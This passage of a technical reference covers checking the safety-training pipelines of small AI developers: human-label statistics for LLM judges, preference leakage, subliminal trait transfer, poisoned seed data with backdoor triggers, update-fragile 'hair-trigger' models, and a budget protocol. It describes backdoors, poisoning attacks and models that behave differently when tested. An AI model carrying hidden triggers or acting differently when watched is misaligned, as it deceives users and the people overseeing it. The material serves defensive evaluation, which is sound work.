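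Fifteen labels may be enough to correct an average quality score, but they reveal little about rare failures. If 3% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 15 will contain no unsafe response 63% of the time, and the developer will then learn nothing about the judge's sensitivity. The judge may also agree with people on every label, in which case prediction-powered inference (PPI) calculates the error bar as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one false alarm and one miss, to keep the error bar from shrinking too much.

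The correction is needed even when agreement is high. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. In one of the simulations for evalstats, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings of a difference between two conditions about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test.

The judge in *SARSteer* also had a kappa of 0.81, on a sample in which 37% of the responses were unsafe. If only 7.4% were unsafe and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its kappa would be about 0.48. The squared correlation between its labels and human labels, which determines how much PPI++ gains from a judge, would fall from 0.68 to 0.31. Arawjo advises aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which the judge would then miss. Developers should therefore measure agreement on a sample with a realistic share of unsafe responses.

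### What it means to find no failures

People sometimes label a whole sample and find nothing unsafe. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent responses is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if a check finds no failures on 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Self-MOA's human evaluation used 30 prompts. With no failures on 300 prompts, the limit is about 1%.

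Even large public tests can't rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 responses would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Reducing that chance below 5% would take almost 3,000 prompts.

The exact version of this limit, the Clopper-Pearson interval, also works when there are some failures. For *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots adapt to a user's state, people checked 360 responses and found 13 safety failures, a rate of 3.6% with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. For one of the models, they found 3 failures in 90 responses, which gives a much wider interval, from 0.7% to 9.4%.

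Comparing two versions of a model takes more labels than checking one. *PresenceBench* found six failures in 72 responses under one set of instructions and one in 72 under another, but the difference could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in unsafe responses from 10% to 5%, a developer needs roughly 430 labels for each version.

These calculations assume independent responses to prompts like the ones the model will receive. Finding no failures on 300 plain requests doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate for jailbreaks. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts also give less information about the overall failure rate than one answer to each of 300, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. They can still differ, however. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 answers to the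 same prompt only 92.5% of the time, and it recommends at least three answers per prompt. Repeated answers help identify which prompts are dangerous, but to estimate the overall rate, a developer should use the human labels on new prompts.

### Sampling the responses that the judge passed

A developer can get more from the same number of labels by dividing the responses into groups, or strata, and taking a random sample from each. The simplest strata are the responses that the judge flagged and those it passed. Suppose that it flags 200 of 4,000 responses and people label 300:

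| | Responses | Labelled | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| Passed | 3,800 | 250 | 5 | 76 |
| All | 4,000 | 300 | 35 | 196 |

The estimated rate is 196 out of 4,000, or 4.9%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 560 labels to be as precise. The judge's own rate of 5% is almost right only because its 80 false alarms roughly cancel out its 76 misses.

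This estimate needs no separate correction, but the developer has to weight each stratum by its size when calculating the judge's sensitivity. The judge flagged 30 of the 35 unsafe responses in the labelled sample, or 86%, but weighting gives 120 of 196, or 61%. The unweighted figure is too high because people labelled a quarter of the flagged responses but only one in 15 of the others. Using it in the Rogan-Gladen formula would leave much of the missed harm uncounted.

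The best way to divide the labels is to give each stratum a number proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses the judge's scores to predict this variation before labelling begins, and assigns more labels to strata where it is likely to be high. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to responses where the judge predicts people's ratings well. This saves the most labels when the judge predicts ratings well for some kinds of response and poorly for others.

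For safety, a developer should limit how many labels are moved away from responses that the judge confidently passed, because its worst mistakes would be there. If a small first sample from this stratum contains no harm, the stratum will seem to need hardly any more labels. In the example, though, a stratum of 3,800 responses with no failures among 30 labels could still contain more than 350 unsafe ones. It makes sense to reserve at least half of the labels for responses that the judge passed.

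The labellers should not see the judge's verdict, which might influence them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its human labels evenly across the judge's score levels and hid both the judge's label and the model's name from the labellers. The paper notes that agreement on such a sample doesn't show how well the judge agrees with humans on ordinary output, because the sample deliberately includes many borderline cases.

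### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

Sometimes a developer wants a yes-or-no answer, such as whether fewer than 5% of responses are unsafe. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that takes the judge's errors into account. It assumes that the model is unsafe unless the evidence shows otherwise. For a limit $\alpha$ on the true failure rate, the test first calculates how many responses the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit:

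$$\alpha' = (1-\text{Sp}) + (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,\alpha$$

It then subtracts a safety margin:

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_{\text{unsafe}}} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The model passes if the judge flags less than $c$. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a model at or above the limit to about 5%. The margin is larger when the calibration set is smaller, so collecting few labels makes it harder to certify a model.

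With the judge and the 500 labels from *SARSteer*, 4,000 judged responses and a limit of 5%, $\alpha'$ is 17.9% and $c$ is 14.7%. The judge would flag about 13.7% of the responses from a perfectly safe model, so a model could pass only if its estimated failure rate, after correction, were below about 1.2%. If the developer ignored the judge and had people label 500 random responses, the model could pass with up to 16 failures, or 3.2%.

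A better judge can reverse this. In experiments on Alpaca-7B's answers from the SafeRLHF data, Feng and colleagues found that when the judge was reliable, their test certified safe models considerably more often than human labels alone did. PPI usually did better still. A test given the judge's exact error rates beat every practical method, which shows how much precision developers lose by estimating those rates. Outside knowledge about the judge can recover some of that precision. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of responses.

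Feng and colleagues warn that their formula may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and they suggest using exact methods such as Clopper-Pearson then. They also say that a developer who tries several judges should use separate data to choose between them. Otherwise, the chosen judge may have scored best on the calibration set by chance.

All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. Labeling errors matter most when the failure rate is low. If 1% of 300 responses are unsafe and people wrongly label 2% of the safe ones unsafe, they will report about six false failures alongside three real ones. A second person should therefore use the same written policy to check every response that the first labels unsafe, plus a sample of the others.

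### Hours and dollars

Reading a response and comparing it with a policy might take two to five minutes. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 per human judgement as an example, which would pay for four minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. The table assumes one label per response.

| Human labels | Highest failure rate still possible if people find none | Hours of work | Cost at $5 each |
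|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1–2.5 | $150 |
| 100 | 3% | 3–8 | $500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10–25 | $1,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 17–42 | $2,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100–250 | $15,000 |

At these prices, a 300-label check costs about five times the $285 of computing for a full run of ARES. Crowdworkers at $1.30 per label would reduce the cost to $390, but they may apply a complicated policy less consistently.

For a small developer, about 300 labels on the finished model is a reasonable target. That is enough to distinguish a failure rate of a few percent from one of 10%, but not to rule out failures that happen once in 1,000 responses. The developer can save money by labelling 30 random responses first. If a fifth of the model's answers are unsafe, those 30 will almost certainly include at least one unsafe answer, and the developer can fix the model before paying for the other 270 labels.

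## How can a whole pipeline be verified?

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong, but not whether the pipeline chose good prompts, whether someone tampered with its seed data, or whether the model will stay safe after its next update. Suppose a judge labels every answer correctly, but the generator disguises every harmful request as a question from a lawyer. The target model could learn to refuse lawyers, and a test using harmful prompts from the same generator would look like a complete success.

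### Use different models to generate, judge and test

A pipeline needs models to generate data, to judge it during training, and to score the finished model. Using one model for all three jobs is convenient but can inflate the final score. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to two sets of general questions.

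Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that the student of model $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The leakage score for two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right)$$

If two students are equally good and each judge picks its own student 62% of the time, the score is about 24%. The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini came out at almost exactly that. The score was lower when the judge was less closely related to the generator:

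| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Not every pair of models showed the effect. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 for both kinds of student. The score was only 5.2% when the students learned through DPO from the large models' preferences instead of imitating their answers. The smallest students had the highest scores, which is a concern for small developers.

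Style seems to explain much of the leakage. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test, changing the judge's prompt didn't reduce its bias, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut the bias by more than half.

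None of these questions tested safety, where a clear refusal leaves less room for subjective judgment. But leakage was worst on subjective questions, so it could affect borderline safety cases. ARES is exposed to this problem because its target model, reward model, main attack generator and judge all come from the Qwen family. Liang and colleagues could easily have checked for it by rescoring the final answers with DeepSeek, their second judge.

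Even judges from different companies are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or architecture, and also when each is more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring shared errors among judges made one system look significantly better in up to 28% of comparisons where the evidence did not support it. A developer should choose a test judge from a different model family than the generator, the target and the training judge, and still have people label a sample.

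### Test on kinds of prompt the loop never saw

After repairing their model, Liang and colleagues ran ARES on it again. The share of generated samples that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% in the first round to 4.3% in the second. They take this as evidence that one round of repair removed the vast majority of discoverable weaknesses. They describe the remaining failures as mostly ambiguous and argue that removing them would make the model refuse too much.

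The drop shows that ARES can no longer find many weaknesses, but other methods might. The second round used the same method to look for the same kinds of weakness. The model could have become safer, but it could also have learned to recognise ARES's style, or the judge could have missed its remaining harmful answers. The repaired model also did well on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which is better evidence because those prompts came from elsewhere. But both test only single text messages, and Liang and colleagues say that ARES is not designed to stop attacks that append a specially optimised string to the request.

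The gap between familiar and new attacks can be huge, as it was for Safin after training with ReSI. To reveal such a gap, the developer should hold back whole kinds of prompt, because a random tenth of the generated prompts would resemble the rest. With a generator like ARES, the developer could remove every academic persona and one style of justification from the list of ingredients before training, then use them only in the test. The test should also include prompts from another source and at least one attack method that the pipeline didn't use. For every disguised harmful request, it should have a harmless one in the same style, to catch a model that has learned to refuse the style.

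### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Reading the training data will catch wrong labels and bad answers, but some problems may not be visible in the text. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model gets an instruction saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

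Cloud and colleagues also showed that a student can learn harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same base model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it can occur between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of topics. One explanation is that a few tokens transmit the trait, at the rare points where teachers with different traits would continue the text differently. Excluding these tokens from training mostly stops the transfer.

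In a May 2026 follow-up, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested how much the data and the training method matter. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful answers on one narrow task, such as medical advice, then used it as the teacher and the original Llama as the student. The student trained on harmless prompts by imitating the teacher's answers, matching the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, or writing its own answers while the teacher scored each token. For the first two methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered out bad answers to the everyday prompts, using stricter limits than in the final test. The table shows how often the student then gave coherent but harmful answers. The original Llama did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

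| Training method | Everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher's scores | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The filter may have let through some mildly bad advice on everyday prompts, so the mathematics results are stronger evidence of a hidden channel. When the student trained on the textbook's own solutions and the teacher supplied only probabilities, the student still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time.

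Askin and colleagues also tested the effects of the teacher and the training text separately. A Qwen student whose teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring gave harmful answers about 52% of the time, whether the text came from that teacher or from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher and the text came from the medical model, the rate was 13%. The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined where it appeared. A developer should therefore run the safety tests on the generator as well as on the data.

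A judge's scores may also pass its traits to the model being trained. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores to train student models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to write invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the student's base model with an added preference for one animal. In 17 of the 46 usable experiments, the student's preferences shifted very slightly towards that animal. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and the student's choices hardly changed. They detected no transfer from judges of another model family, which is another reason to mix families.

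It is unclear how much small developers should worry about subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only at some LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, but small developers mostly use LoRA and often keep the same system prompt, so they often meet the conditions in which it occurs.

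The riskiest choice is probably to generate responses with a modified version of the target model, such as a copy altered to stop refusing. An unmodified model from another family is safer in this respect. Whichever generator the developer uses, the final test should cover topics that the safety data did not, and run both with and without the system prompt from training. Researchers are also working on direct audits, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an inherited trait from the student's LoRA update without access to the training data.

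### Poisoned seed data

Subliminal transfer can happen by accident, but someone can also plant bad examples on purpose. Most pipelines start from public prompts and preference pairs, which makes those datasets a target. A common attack plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The number was the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when these contained a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little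 difference. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the backdoor.

Preference data can also be poisoned. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers altered 10% of a set of HH-RLHF pairs so that the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI. A Qwen model ranked the planted answer higher in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before DPO and 99.6% after, yet its score on the HH benchmark still improved. The effect on new prompts was more limited. *SAFER* (2025) shows that an attacker may need to change far fewer labels. Flipping 0.5% to 5% of labels, chosen for their effect on safety, made small reward models substantially worse at judging safety but not at judging ordinary chat.

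Generating new responses removes much of this risk, but not all. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, used models trained on poisoned data to write synthetic data. Less than 0.1% of the synthetic data contained the poison, because ordinary prompts rarely touched on the poisoned topic. However, the researchers also designed an attack that does spread through synthetic data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that having a model rewrite poisoned text removed crude attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

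A small developer can take only the prompts from a public dataset and have a trusted model write and label the responses. Reading a sample is still worthwhile, but it can miss a small attack. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one. A backdoor's trigger has to appear in many of the poisoned examples, so the developer should also use a program to search for unusual phrases that recur. The developer should record the source and version of every dataset so that it can find and remove the affected examples if someone later reports a problem.

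### Why a safe model may not stay safe

Even a model that passes every test may become unsafe after its next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a black-box test, which looks only at the model's answers and not at its parameters, cannot rule this out.

The theorem assumes a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a prompt and an unacceptable answer. A model is aligned if it never gives any of these answers. It is robustly aligned for a given update dataset if it also gives none of them after one training step of any size on that data. The theorem states that an aligned model is not necessarily robustly aligned, and that even unlimited questioning can't establish that a model is robustly aligned.

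The proof relies on the fact that different parameters can produce identical answers. Suppose that a tiny model multiplies its input by two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, it returns its input unchanged. With $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$ it does exactly the same, so no test of its answers can tell the two versions apart. A training step changes each number in proportion to the other one. If the input is 1 and the step is 0.01 times the other number, the results are

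$$(1-0.01)(1-0.01) \approx 0.98, \qquad (10-0.001)(0.1-0.1) = 0$$

The first version has barely changed, while the second now returns zero. Bakman and colleagues apply the same method to a large network by multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse, which leaves every answer unchanged. They choose the matrix so that one step on the update data produces a forbidden answer. A network with more spare parameters can hold more hidden forbidden answers.

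The theorem assumes a network with enough spare parameters and some mild mathematical conditions. It shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. The researchers also built fragile language models by deliberately training them to give safe answers before an update and harmful ones after it. The table shows the share of safe answers on AdvBench before and after a single training step on 32 harmless examples.

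| Model | Before the update | After a step on general instructions | After a step on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility arises naturally. Ordinary fine-tuning usually does less damage, as it did in the GR-SAP experiments.

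A developer with access to the parameters can check for this fragility by copying the model, training the copy briefly on data like that planned for the next update, and repeating the safety tests. The trial data should resemble the real data, because the fragile models mostly passed the tests after a training step on mathematics. A successful trial does not guarantee that later updates will be safe, so the developer must repeat the tests after each one. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware also changes its parameters, so the final test should use the exact version that users will get.

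Some models detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so test prompts should look as much like real use as possible.

### What a fair comparison with human data requires

These checks can show that a pipeline has produced a safe enough model, but not that human data would have done worse. To show that, a researcher would have to train the same base model on automated and human data, with the same training method and the same number of attempts to find good settings. The poor result for Gemma 2 on the PKU data, for example, may have come from an unsuitable setting.

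When automated and human-curated data are compared, both should cost the same, including staff time. The human data should also be new. If the automated pipeline can probe the target model and train on its responses, the people producing the human data should be able to as well. Otherwise the comparison mixes the value of human judgement with the disadvantages of an old dataset.

Each experiment needs several runs, because chance can make one dataset look better. Kim and Choi handled this by training models in pairs that shared the same starting parameters and prompts. If the two kinds of data were equally good, three pairs would still all favour the same one 25% of the time. With six pairs, this would happen only 3% of the time. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

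Finally, people should score the answers without knowing which data produced them, and check for over-refusal as well as harm. Neither ARES nor Self-MOA has been compared in this way. The new human attacks alone would cost thousands of dollars, so larger laboratories or public funders would have to pay for the comparison.

### A protocol for one GPU and $1,000

The following protocol was assembled for this reference, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for a developer who wants to use LoRA to make a chat model with about 8 billion parameters safer. It assumes that an A100 rents for $2 an hour (close to Lambda's price in November 2026) and that each human label costs $1.30. The 55 hours of GPU time are a rough estimate.

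| Step | Problem it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the safety rules. Set aside 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts about the product, plus one kind of jailbreak. | Testing on the training data | Staff time |
| 2. Test the original model and have people label 30 of its answers. | Training that isn't needed, or a judge that applies the wrong rules | $49 |
| 3. Run public prompts on the model and keep up to 1,200 that it answers badly. Add as many harmless lookalikes. Have the model write new answers with the rules in its prompt, and filter them with a guard model. | Old responses, and data that doesn't fit the model | $40 |
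| 4. Have people read 100 examples, and search all of them for unusual repeated phrases. | Wrong labels and crude poisoning | $130 |
| 5. Train three times with different random seeds. | A lucky run | $20 |
| 6. Score all three models on the reserved prompts and on public tests, with a judge from another model family. | Preference leakage, narrow learning and over-refusal | $30 |
| 7. Choose one model. Have people label 300 of its answers to new harmful prompts, and have a second person check 60. | Judge errors | $468 |
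| 8. Train a copy briefly on typical product data, compress it if necessary, and repeat step 6. | Safety that disappears after an update | $10 |
| Reserve | | $253 |

The developer should decide before training what counts as a pass. A reasonable rule would require fewer unsafe answers than the original model gave, no dangerous answers to the 30 harmful product prompts, and a drop of at most 3 percentage points in the share of harmless requests answered, the same tolerance as in ReSI. If the three models in step 5 differ widely, the developer should find out why before paying for labels.

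Half of the 300 answers in step 7 should be to plain harmful requests and half to the reserved kind of jailbreak. If people find no failures among 150 answers, the true failure rate for that kind of request could still be about 2%. If the rules are complicated, staff could label the answers instead, which would save $390 but take 10 to 25 hours.

If the model fails, the reserve pays for another round of training and more than 100 new labels. Those labels must be for new prompts, because the developer will have used the old failures to fix the model. After a later update, repeating steps 6 and 8 costs about $40. The developer also needs new human labels if the update trained the model against a judge, or if the model now answers noticeably differently.
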